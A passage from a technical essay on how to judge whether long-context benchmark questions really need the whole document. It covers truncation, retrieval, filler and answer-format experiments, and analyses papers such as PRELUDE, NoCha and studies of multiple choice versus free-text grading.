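Suppose the next word in a novel is "neighbour". Given the last 32 tokens, a model's top prediction is "friend". Given 48, its top prediction is "neighbour", with a probability of 40% against 30% for the runner-up, but that gap is too small to count. Given 64, the probabilities are 55% and 20%, which is a large enough gap, so the minimal context length is 64 tokens.

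Vakilian and colleagues applied this to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and six collections of English text. Three collections contained news articles, Wikipedia articles and Reddit stories of at least 1,000 tokens, of which they used the first 1,000. The other three contained government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. They sampled 100 positions in each of 100 documents per collection. They hid earlier text by masking it, so the remaining tokens kept their original position numbers.

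In the long documents, 75% to 80% of the sampled predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. For all the collections together, the share was roughly 80% to 90%, according to the paper's results section. The number of predictions that needed a given length of context fell steeply as that length grew, roughly following a power law. The researchers found similar patterns in other languages and in mathematical and medical texts.

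The search began at 32 tokens and, for long documents, continued in steps of 64, so 96 was only the second length the researchers tried. The method cannot distinguish a prediction that needs four tokens from one that needs 30.

A more serious limit is that the sample includes only tokens the model predicted correctly and confidently when it had the full text. This filter excludes the models' general failures, but it also excludes any token that depends on distant text the model failed to use, and such tokens would be the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. The 75% to 80% is therefore a share of successful predictions by fairly small models, not of all the words in a text or of benchmark questions.

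The definition also treats "friend" as a failure, though it might be a perfectly good continuation. Vakilian and colleagues therefore offer a variant that ignores the actual next word and compares the model's whole list of probabilities, *p*, with and without the earlier text:

DaMCL(*s*, *ε*) = the smallest *l* for which JSD(*p*(*s*[−*l*:]), *p*(*s*)) ≤ *ε*.

The Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. With a tolerance *ε* of 0.2, most predictions again needed little context. With a tolerance of 0.1, the context lengths needed were spread much more evenly, and in the shorter documents many predictions needed nearly the whole text. How local language appears to be depends partly on how closely predictions from the shortened text must match those from the full text.

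The variant can also help evaluators find items that need distant text. Vakilian and colleagues measured the distance between a model's predictions from the last 32 tokens and its predictions from the full text, and flagged cases where it exceeded 0.6. On government reports and Reddit stories, this flagged 80% to 90% of the cases that a separate method, which used the correct next word, classified as needing long context. It wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the others.

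### What perplexity leaves out

If most tokens are predictable from nearby text, a score that averages over all tokens will mainly reflect nearby text. The usual score of this kind is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, ..., *x*ᵢ₋₁)).

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

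Suppose that 20 tokens in a text of 1,000 depend on something several pages back. A model that cannot look that far back gives each of them a probability of 1/32 instead of 1/2, which adds 4 bits to the loss on each. The average loss over all 1,000 tokens therefore rises by only 0.08 bits, and perplexity by about 6%. The model could offset this whole increase by predicting ordinary phrases slightly better. Vakilian and colleagues conclude that perplexity may obscure progress on long-context reasoning, even in documents with real long-range dependencies.

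LAMBADA shows the effect within one set of texts. The largest models of von Oswald and colleagues predicted the missing last word with 24.6% accuracy using an attention window of four and 48.9% using full attention. Their perplexity over all the words in the passages improved only from 29.9 to 27.2.

The gap between models with a limited window and models with full attention is wider in longer texts. Averaged over six collections, the model with a 1,024-token window had a perplexity of 13.97 and the one with full attention 13.79, a difference of about 1%. On FDA, a test of finding details in regulatory documents, the limited-window model scored 26.7% and the full-attention model 71.0%. Those details are mostly at the very beginning of inputs that average 2,000 tokens. On SQuAD, where the answers are mostly within the last 1,000 tokens, the limited-window model did slightly better, 47.7% against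 46.9%.

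## Shortening and searching long documents

Deleting part of a document avoids the relaying that complicates tests with attention windows, so it is a cleaner way to find out how much of the document a question needs. There are three common checks:

1. Withhold the document. The model gets only the question and any answer options.
2. Supply retrieved passages. A search program splits the document into chunks of, say, 500 tokens, ranks them by how closely they match the question and passes on the best ones. (The usual name for this is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.)
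3. Cut the document to a fraction of its length, such as a half or a quarter.

Every outcome has more than one explanation:

| Check | If the score holds up | If the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the document | The model remembers the text, knows the subject or uses clues in the question | The model needs something from the document, though one sentence may be enough |
| Supply retrieved passages | A few passages are enough, or the model never needed the document | The evidence is scattered, or the search missed it |
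| Cut the document | The model did not need the missing text, or could not use it anyway | The cut removed something the model needed, which may again be one sentence |

Suppose a model scores 40% without the document, 70% with five passages from it and 72% with the whole text. The full document adds 32 points, and the five passages alone add 30. If the five passages had raised the score only to 45%, the evaluator would have to check whether the search had found the relevant text before calling the questions global.

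### Removing the middle or removing the filler

Evaluators often shorten a document by cutting out its middle. To keep a share *α* of a text of length *L*, they keep the first *αL*/2 tokens and the last *αL*/2. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, compared this with removing only filler. The experiment used the same items at 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of their length, from four benchmarks:

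- BABILong scatters short statements, such as "Mary went to the kitchen", through the text of old books. The model has to work out where a person or an object is.
- GraphWalks lists the one-way links of a graph and asks which points a step-by-step search reaches from a given start.
- MRCR v2 is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. The model has to repeat one particular reply.
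- *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a long list of short texts and asks, for example, which category is the most common.

To remove only filler, Arjmandi first had to identify what each question needs. On BABILong, a program finds every planted statement and thins out the book text between them. On GraphWalks, it keeps all the links that leave any point within reach of the start, and on MRCR v2 it keeps the repeated requests with their replies. These are the changes in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a nominal 25% of the text remains:

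| Benchmark | What the cut removes | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | The middle | −0.138† | −0.175† | −0.433† | −0.613† |
| BABILong | Filler only | +0.083† | +0.104† | +0.008 | +0.017 |
| GraphWalks | The middle | −0.352† | −0.427† | −0.407† | −0.397† |
| GraphWalks | Filler only | +0.083 | 0.000 | −0.041 | +0.040 |
| MRCR v2 | The middle | −0.088 | −0.655† | −0.565† | Not run |
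| MRCR v2 | Filler only | +0.198 | −0.112† | −0.060 | Not run |

† Statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

GPT-5.5's scores on BABILong fall from 0.921 to 0.700, 0.537 and 0.308 as more of the middle of the text is cut. When only filler is cut, the scores are 0.933, 0.925, 0.904 and 0.950. Cutting the middle removed the planted statements, but an evaluator who saw only the falling scores might conclude that the questions depend on the whole text. With 25% of the text left, cutting the middle preserved every planted statement in only 0.8% of the BABILong items. On GraphWalks, the remaining links still led to the correct answer in 26% of items.

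The contrast is real, but two details of the BABILong test exaggerate it. Not every planted statement matters to the question, so more than 0.8% of the items must have remained answerable. A quarter of the items contain no filler, so the filler-only method presumably left them unchanged, while removing the middle cut into the statements. A fairer comparison uses the 20 items that need one statement and have 32,000 tokens of text. On these, Opus 4.7's score fell from 0.95 to 0.30 when the middle was removed, and from 1.00 to 0.95 when the filler was removed.

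On GraphWalks, the program identifies filler links by running the same search the question requires. The flat scores show that the filler links are unnecessary, but not that a solver could know this before running the search.

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 did better on BABILong with less filler. Arjmandi suggests that the larger models did not improve because they were already at their ceiling. This explanation fits GPT-5.5 but not Opus 4.7, which got more than a quarter of the items wrong with or without the filler. Haiku's gain started from 0.196 on the complete texts, barely better than picking one of BABILong's six places at random. Some of its errors may come from the format, because the scoring accepts only an exact answer on the first line.

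Oolong serves as a control because every entry in the list counts toward the answer, so there is no filler to remove. Arjmandi removed entries and recalculated the correct answer for those that remained. None of the three Claude models' scores changed significantly, so the result does not support the paper's remark that removing entries damages accuracy. In 73% of cases, the most or least common category was the same in a quarter of the text as in all of it, so a model may be able to answer a question about every line of a document from a decent sample of the lines.

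### What a truncation curve can show

*LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the middle-cutting method to its own benchmark of 1,934 questions on court cases, company reports, game records and computer code. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 16.0% with 16,000 tokens of each document and 24.2% with 128,000 tokens. The paper concludes that models use information from the middle of a document, not only from its edges.

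The rise supports that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that the questions require a model to connect evidence from many places. A question about a single sentence would produce a rising curve too, since the sentence is more likely to survive a smaller cut. Suppose a question needs *m* pieces of information at random, independent positions. If a share *α* of the text remains, all the pieces survive with probability *α*^*m*, and the expected accuracy is

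*A*(*α*) = *α*^*m* × *a* + (1 − *α*^*m*) × *g*,

where *a* is the accuracy on the full text and *g* the accuracy of guessing. Here is the prediction for *a* = 92% and *g* = 1/6, with GPT-5.5's results on BABILong for comparison:

| Share of text left | Prediction for one piece | Prediction for three pieces | GPT-5.5, middle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 75% | 73% | 48% | 70% |
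| 50% | 54% | 26% | 54% |
| 25% | 36% | 18% | 31% |

GPT-5.5's results closely follow the one-piece curve, although two thirds of these items require two or three statements. This is probably because the statements aren't positioned randomly. The latest statement about a person is often enough to tell where they are, and it tends to come near the end of the text, which truncation keeps. Even the shape of a truncation curve therefore doesn't reliably show how many pieces an item requires.

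Another problem with the LooGLE v2 curve is that some of Llama's failures probably have little to do with what is in the document. Llama scored between 16% and 19% on the three groups of four-option game questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

He and colleagues also tested retrieval, on 645 of the questions. Llama scored 26.3% with the full text, 24.7% with the 128 best-matching chunks and 12.3% with only four. They take this as a sign that the evidence is scattered. On one type of finance question, which asks for a measure such as a profit ratio, 64 chunks gave a higher score than the whole report (70.6% against 61.8%).

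Their most informative experiment replaces the finance reports with just the figures and formulas needed for each answer:

| Model | Full reports | Needed figures and formulas only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.3% | 96.0% |
| o3-mini | 57.0% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.8% | 93.3% |

When models get only this minimal information, scores rise in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and task, although the paper's discussion describes a substantial drop in most tasks. For the stronger models, then, the hard part of the finance questions was finding and extracting the right numbers. The remaining reasoning is easy for them, so low scores on the full reports are a poor measure of reasoning depth.

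### Adding filler

An evaluator can also lengthen a short item without changing the reasoning it requires. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg did this in *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) and found that models' performance fell long before the input reached the maximum length the models could accept.

A model might do worse on a padded item because it can't find the relevant sentences. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tests this by asking models to recite the evidence. When the researchers padded 1,000 MMLU questions to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B still repeated all the evidence word for word in 970 cases. Performance on maths, question-answering and coding tasks fell substantially across five models, even when the models recited the evidence perfectly. It also fell when the researchers masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it, which suggests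 that length hurts performance even without distracting content.

Another possible cause is that models write less reasoning when the input is longer, as *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found. A few hundred tokens of added text shortened the average reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18%, and longer additions halved it. In 50 runs on each of 30 olympiad-level maths problems, most of the lost accuracy was on problems of medium or high difficulty.

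These results complicate any comparison between short and long documents. Models score lower on MMLU questions surrounded by 30,000 irrelevant tokens, even though the added text does not make the questions global. Lower scores on longer documents may therefore be due to length alone.

### One sentence or a whole novel

People who have read a document can say how much of it a question needs. For NoCha, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, paid readers of recent novels to write pairs of claims about the same event or character, one true and one false. A model reads the book, judges each claim separately and gets credit only if it is right about both, so guessing earns 25%. Annotators then sorted 121 of the 1,001 pairs by the evidence needed to check them:

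| Evidence needed | Share of the 121 pairs | Six models with the whole book | GPT-4o with 5 excerpts | GPT-4o with 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

This is the order we would expect if the labels are right, although the top row is based on only 15 pairs. With five excerpts, GPT-4o scored close to chance on the whole-book claims. With fifty excerpts, which made up 17% of a book on average, it did better on all three types.

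Even claims that could be checked against one or two sentences were much harder for models than standard tests of finding a planted sentence. Karpinska and colleagues suspect that a planted sentence stands out because it does not fit the surrounding text. They also ran a natural version of the padding experiment with collections of short stories. Claude 3 Opus's score fell by as much as 44.5 percentage points when it was given a whole collection instead of only the relevant story, while the scores of two Gemini models changed little.

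Once models have trained on a novel or on discussions of it, the novel no longer tests how they handle an unfamiliar text. The public part of NoCha consists of claims about classic novels, and *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o judged 80.2% of these claims correctly without the book. This figure isn't comparable with the pair scores in the table because it scores claims individually, and guessing would get 50% of them right. If the errors were independent, it would correspond to about 64% of pairs. The result does show that models can handle much of a benchmark designed around whole books without being given the books.

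*SagaScale* (2026), which also uses questions about complete novels, compares methods of supplying the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.1% with simple retrieval, 60.6% when it could direct its own searches and 79.6% with the full text. OpenAI's o1 scored lowest with the full text, at 51.7% against 64.4% with its own searches, but the scoring program could not parse 31.1% of its full-text answers. If those were counted as wrong, o1 got about 75% of the rest right.

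### Judging a character's invented past

Yu and colleagues wanted questions about famous books, but with answers a model could not have memorised. They had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o invent earlier lives for supporting characters, and four annotators who knew the books well decided whether each detail was consistent with the story. The resulting benchmark, PRELUDE, has 795 items on 13 books. In one item, Abbé Faria of *The Count of Monte Cristo* secretly studies an Indian medical text and becomes an expert on poisons. The annotators marked this as a contradiction because he never shows medical knowledge in the novel.

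The paper also proposes criteria for judging long-document benchmarks. Most of them express a difference between two scores as a share of the available range. Let *R* be the score from guessing:

- Beyond memorisation: (human score − GPT-4o's score without the document) / (human score − *R*).
- Global dependency: (score with the 20 best passages − score with the single best passage) / (score with the 20 best passages − *R*). The search uses the correct answer as well as the question, so that it finds good evidence.
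- Depth of reasoning: (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − *R*), with both models reading the same 20 passages.

Yu and colleagues test two further criteria by comparing people's scores with the best machine's, and scores on original passages with scores on summaries of the same total length. A benchmark that a model can solve from summaries does not test attention to detail.

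| Benchmark | Beyond memorisation | Global dependency | Depth of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench (multiple choice) | 31% | 2% | 30% |
| DetectiveQA | 63% | 37% | 22% |
| NarrativeQA | 49% | 11% | 52% |
| NoCha (public part) | 36% | 69% | 38% |
| PRELUDE | 81% | 67% | 67% |

The ideas behind the criteria are sensible, and the 2% for ∞Bench is convincing because one passage gives 84% accuracy and 20 passages give 85%. PRELUDE's own figures are much weaker evidence. Each benchmark contributed only about 100 questions, and scores on PRELUDE were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its global dependency, (59 − 53)/(59 − 50), depends on a difference of about six questions, and its depth, (56 − 52)/(56 − 50), on about four. A score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of five percentage points, so even the strong model may have been guessing. The depth criterion also measures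 how much a better model helps, for whatever reason, rather than the number of dependent steps.

Yu and colleagues give another argument that PRELUDE is global, which is that 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of the book. The figure apparently comes from the annotators' labels:

| Label | Items |
|---|---|
| Contradicts one detail in the book | 94 |
| Contradicts the plot, a character's motives or the book's style more broadly | 267 |
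| Consistent, and fills a gap in the story | 270 |
| Consistent, but hardly related to the plot | 164 |

Removing the 94 local contradictions leaves 701 of 795 items, or 88%, but this figure counts every consistent item as needing scattered evidence. A careful reader may have to check the whole book to rule out a contradiction, but that is different from combining several passages to reach an answer. Another 267 items, or 34% of the total, are labeled as broader contradictions, and some of these don't need scattered evidence either. For example, one prequel gives a general magical speed in a realistic historical novel, and a reader could notice the mismatch after almost any chapter. The share of items that needs scattered evidence could be higher than 34%, but 88% is an upper limit.

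On 100 items that people also answered, the systems scored as follows. The last column counts an answer only if the reasoning behind it was valid as well:

| System | Right answer, no book | Right answer, 40 retrieved passages | Right answer and valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 62.0% | Not checked |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.7% | 64.0% | 45% (with passages) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0% | 66.0% | 47% (in both conditions) |
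| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3% | 66.3% | 47% (with passages) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7% | 63.3% | 43% (no book) |

People who knew the books scored 82%, or 79% when their reasoning also had to be valid. OpenAI's DeepResearch, which searched the web, scored 63% and 51% on the same two measures.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well without the book as with 40 passages from it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better without them. Models may remember these novels well enough to judge some of the items, so withholding the text does not necessarily remove the information in it. The passages also made several models more likely to declare a contradiction over a minor or debatable point. Yu and colleagues conclude that models are poor at reasoning over long contexts, but none of their settings gives a model the complete book. The results could also mean that 40 passages, about 20,000 tokens from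 books averaging 408,000, are a poor substitute for the full text.

Guessing on a two-way choice can explain the gap between right answers and valid reasoning. A model that solves 43% of the items and guesses the rest should get 43% + 57%/2 = 71.5% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.7%, slightly less. Its score overstates its understanding of the books, but a special shortcut isn't needed to explain it.

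### Local questions and divisible questions

SagaScale's retrieval scores depend on how well a model searches, and newer agents search much better. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, stored each document as a file and gave models ordinary command-line tools for searching it and reading short excerpts. When a model's context approached a fixed limit, it wrote a summary of its progress and continued in a fresh context. The limit was 16,000 tokens for these results, except on Needle in a Haystack, where it was 48,000:

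| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, searching | GPT-5.6 Sol, full input | GPT-5.6 Sol, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (varied documents) | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| LOONG (several documents at once) | 70.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| AA-LCR (sets of reports) | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Needle in a Haystack (one planted sentence) | 60.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% |
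| RULER (planted facts, word counts) | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
| Counting-Stars (32 planted numbers) | 98.5% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| BABILong | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |

The only loss is 0.4 points. Some of Opus 4.5's gains may arise simply because the full RULER inputs exceeded its context limit. They had 256,000 or 500,000 tokens, and Belcak and colleagues list the limit as 200,000. But GPT-5.6 Sol can fit all of these inputs in its context, and it gained about as much.

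Many of the questions in these benchmarks are probably local. On LongBench v2 and LOONG, the total text in most of the agents' conversations stayed roughly the same as the documents grew, and most runs needed at most one summary. But Counting-Stars requires finding 32 numbers spread throughout a text, and an agent with a small context still recovers them almost perfectly. Such a question is global but divisible, because a solver can deal with each part separately and keep only a short list or a running total.

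The search tools do some of this work. A search command scans the entire file and returns only the matching lines or the number of matches. If an agent uses this to count how often a name occurs in a novel, it adds a single number to its context, although the answer depends on every page. The amount of text that reaches the model can therefore greatly understate how much of the document is needed to answer the question.

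Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic half of Oolong can be divided in this way, since a program could ask a model to label each entry separately and then add up the labels. They defend the format because real users tend to upload a whole file and ask one question about it. Splitting the file would also hide how hard the whole task is. Each entry is easy to label, yet most of the models they tested scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of a sample of its attempts, apparently because it labelled the entries one by one until it ran out of room.

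The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of a fantasy role-playing game played over many episodes, and asks about dice rolls and spells. The transcripts are harder to split because players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later or revise what happened. But the answers come from statistics that fans compiled for each episode, so a system could often answer a question about 24 episodes by processing them one at a time.

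An agent could also work through GraphWalks in parts, looking up the links from one point, then from each point those links lead to, without ever holding more than a small part of the list. Unlike the labels in Oolong, these lookups have to happen in order, because each result determines what to search for next. An evaluator can use the record of an agent's searches to tell which kind of question it answered. A local question should need one or two excerpts, however long the document is. If the agent needs many, the evaluator can check whether it could have requested them all at the start or had to read some before it could identify the others.

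## Changing the answer format

The checks so far change what a model reads. An evaluator can also keep the question the same and change how the model has to answer.

Suppose a solver works on the clinic question from the first section and gets 10:50 as its answer, the time when the fifth appointment ends. If it has to write its own answer, it gets the question wrong. If it sees the options, it notices that 10:50 is not among them, which reveals the mistake without giving away the answer, so it rereads the question and picks 10:30.

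| Format | What the model does | What the options can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Options from the start | Reads the question and options, reasons, then picks one | Clues in the wording, elimination, a check on mistakes, the expected form of the answer |
| Free text | Reads only the question, reasons and writes an answer | Nothing |
| Delayed options | Reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and picks one | Help with the final choice |
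| "None of the above" | Picks from a list in which this phrase replaces one option | The same as options from the start, but the correct answer may be missing |

### How much the options add

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared these formats on 15 benchmarks and 27 models. Some benchmarks, such as MMLU, were originally multiple-choice. The researchers converted these to free text by hiding the options and dropping questions that refer to them, such as those beginning "Which of the following". This left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. Other benchmarks, such as GSM8K, originally had no options, so the researchers used multiple-choice versions.

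Their measure of exploitation compares accuracy with options, *A*_MC, and accuracy in free text, *A*_FT. For *k* options it is

*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT × (*k* − 1)/*k*.

With four options, 90% accuracy with options and 60% without, *E* = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

*E* = *A*_MC − [*A*_FT + (1 − *A*_FT)/*k*].

The part in square brackets is the guessing formula from the first section, with the free-text score as the share of items solved. In the example, it equals 60% + 10% = 70%. The model loses 30 points without options. Guessing accounts for 10 of them, and *E* is the other 20.

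*E* has a ceiling because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's o3 answered 77.3% of the questions correctly in free text, so its *E* with four options could not have exceeded 0.17. A strong model may therefore have a low *E* only because its free-text accuracy was already high.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which always write a chain of thought before answering. Nearly every model also scored higher than its free-text score plus guessing would predict. Among reasoning models, size did not predict *E*. The three highest values came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, partly because the larger reasoning models did better in free text.

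A model might work out a slightly wrong answer and pick the closest option. This happened in about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with options. Chandak and colleagues also found that models usually try to solve a multiple-choice question first, and if their answer is not on the list, they try again or examine each option in turn. The list gives them a hint that an open question doesn't, but using it still takes reasoning, so "exploitation" is a rather loaded name for *E*.

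Some of *E* may also come from strict grading. Raman and colleagues graded answers with a program that compares numbers and formulas. If the stored answer is 3.14, a model that writes 3.1416 gets no credit, although it would have picked 3.14 from a list.

The researchers conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for free-text performance if models reason only before they see the options. To test this, they had models without built-in reasoning write out their working and then name a letter immediately. Some models lost correct answers at this last step. The reported rate of such errors was 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B but only 0.8% for Llama 3 8B. The researchers therefore counted a question as solved if either the free-text answer or the delayed choice was right. Call this accuracy *A*_S, and let *A*_O be the accuracy from the options alone. What a model gains by reading the question and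 options together is then

*E*_QMC = (*A*_MC − *A*_O) − (*A*_S − 1/*k*).

With four options, a model that scores 90% in the ordinary format, 35% from the options alone and 70% with delayed options has an *E*_QMC of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The subtraction is rough because a model that can answer an item from the options alone may also be able to solve it. All but one of the models in this comparison had a positive value. Most reasoning models can't name a letter without reasoning again, but reasoning can be switched off in Qwen3 models. With it off for the final choice, they had higher values than any model without built-in reasoning.

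Given only MMLU-Pro's harder options, most models without built-in reasoning still beat guessing, although they did worse than on MMLU after normalising for the number of options. Reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than the other models gained from MMLU's. Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned model, by contrast, had done better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

### Taking away easy eliminations

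*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much models gain by ruling out weak options. The method combines the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and has the model assign an option to each question. Five questions with four options each produce a list of 20. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it, but one that relied on eliminating three poor distractors now faces plausible answers to the other questions. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy the elimination credit.

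On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% (a credit of 0.03), and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7% (a credit of 0.24). The longer list does not seem to be the cause, because when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups, every text model scored at least as high on QuALITY as it did with ordinary multiple choice.

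In this experiment the weakest models gained most from the options, whereas Raman and colleagues found the largest gaps in strong models. The two studies measure different things, however. A combined list still shows the correct answer, so a model can use it to notice a mistake and try again. Eltahir and colleagues also had the models answer directly, with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting, which limits such retries.

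### Revealing the options at the last step

Options could help an agent even more than a model that answers in one go, because they could tell it what to look for. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested this on six benchmarks of questions about videos:

1. The agent investigates the video without seeing the options, and the researchers save every step.
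2. They return to a saved step, show the options and let the agent continue. If they choose the last step, all it can do is pick an option.
3. They compare the result with a run in which the agent had the options from the start.

These results are for an agent called Gaia. Two language models graded its free-text answers from 0 to 100, and the free-text column gives the share that each rated 80 or more. For the "matched" column, another model picked the option closest to each free-text answer, without seeing the video.

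| Benchmark | Chance | No video | Options from the start | Free text (two graders) | Free text, matched to an option | Options at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 42.2% | 85.5% | 55.5% / 55.2% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 44.4% | 81.0% | 18.2% / 24.2% | 72.8% | 80.8% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 38.3% | 82.3% | 58.7% / 53.3% | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 42.7% | 68.3% | 51.6% / 55.2% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
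| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.2% | 80.6% | 64.1% / 70.9% | 73.6% | 78.9% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 27.7% | 67.8% | 41.6% / 35.6% | 47.2% | 66.6% |

Gaia scored above chance on all six benchmarks even without the video. One EgoSchema question asks about the steps someone takes to work with clay and a clay mould, and only the correct option mentions a mould. Another asks for two materials used to stir paint, and only one option names two.

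Video agents scored about the same whether they saw the answer options from the start or only at the last step. Across three agents and six benchmarks, the scores differed by at most 3.4 points. When an agent saw the options halfway through, searches for video clips rose from 4.0% to 10.1% of its next steps, and it inspected frames closely less often. But it did not stop earlier or look at different parts of the video. The options therefore help mostly when the agent chooses its answer.

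### An exploited option or an unclear question?

On EgoSchema, Gaia scored 81.0% with answer options, 18.2% in free text and 80.8% when the options came last. If the 63-point gap between the first two scores measured exploitation of the options, Gaia would have understood very few of the videos.

Much of this gap probably comes from the grading. The reference answer for the clay question is the text of the correct option, that the person uses a mould to shape clay into bricks. Someone who watched the video might reasonably describe how the person prepares the clay, fills the mould and empties it, and the question doesn't indicate that one short sentence is enough. Piercy and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer in different words can lose credit, and that this inflates the gap by an unknown amount.

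The first grader rated Gaia's free-text answers on EgoSchema 55 out of 100 on average, so many of them were partly right. With a cutoff of 80, most of these count as failures. Averaged over all benchmarks, systems and graders, the gap between multiple choice and free text is 13 points with a cutoff of 50, 29 with 80 and 42 with 90.

Matching the free-text answers to options raises Gaia's EgoSchema score from 18.2% to 72.8%, which closes 87% of the gap without showing the agent any options. But matching can give credit for a vague answer if it is closer to the correct option than to the other four. On Video-MME v2, matching closes only about a fifth of the gap measured by the first grader. For most of the questions in that gap, the written answer apparently lacked the information needed to identify the correct option, although the agent could identify it once it saw the list.

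The high scores with delayed options do not rule out shortcuts either. Piercy and colleagues call the search "faithful" because the agent conducts it without options, but the final choice can still draw on clues in their wording. Gaia got 44.4% on EgoSchema without any video. If it solved a share *p* of the items from its search and had a 44.4% chance on the rest, then

0.808 = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.444,

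so *p* is about 65%. This is a rough estimate, because items that are hard with the video may also be harder without it. Still, 65% is much closer to the multiple-choice score than to the 18.2%.

### Answer matching

Free-text scores are easier to interpret if the questions have one clear answer and the grader accepts different wordings. Chandak and colleagues propose a method called answer matching:

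1. Select questions that are specific enough to answer without options and have only one correct answer.
2. Give the model the question alone and let it write an answer.
3. Give a second model the question, the answer and the reference answer, and ask whether the two answers mean the same thing.

The second model does not have to solve the question. This makes its task easier than that of a language model that judges an answer without a reference. The researchers compared several methods on hard competition problems answered by Qwen2.5 7B, where a program could check the answers. Agreement with the program is 1 if perfect and 0 if no better than chance:

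| Method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the program, the model picked the right option but got the free-text answer wrong. Judging the options separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but agreed with the program on far fewer problems than answer matching did. Two formats can therefore produce similar scores while marking different problems correct.

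For questions answered in words, people graded 800 responses from MMLU-Pro and 800 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When recent language models graded the responses, their grades matched the human grades about as closely as the human graders' matched each other's.

When models had to answer GPQA Diamond questions in free text instead of choosing from four options, accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested in 2025 scored 60%. Vague questions cannot explain much of this drop, because two annotators had confirmed that each of these questions was specific and had a single answer. Guessing explains part of it, since a model that scores 60% in free text would score 70% with four options if it guessed on the remaining questions. The ranking of the models also changed, and some open-weight models fell considerably.

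The main drawback is that filtering removed more than half of the questions, and those that remained were more often about science and mathematics. A free-text score on the filtered set therefore covers a narrower range of subjects than the original benchmark. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher, for instance by giving several answers at once.

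### The same questions in both formats

Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, wrote 1,080 questions about recordings of ten minutes to more than two hours and posed each one in both formats. A model's free-text answer earned points for meeting a list of criteria. For five closed models, the researchers counted an answer as a pass if it earned at least 80% of the points and as a failure if it earned at most 20%:

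| | Right with options | Wrong with options |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in free text | 21% | 6% |
| Failure in free text | 19% | 15% |

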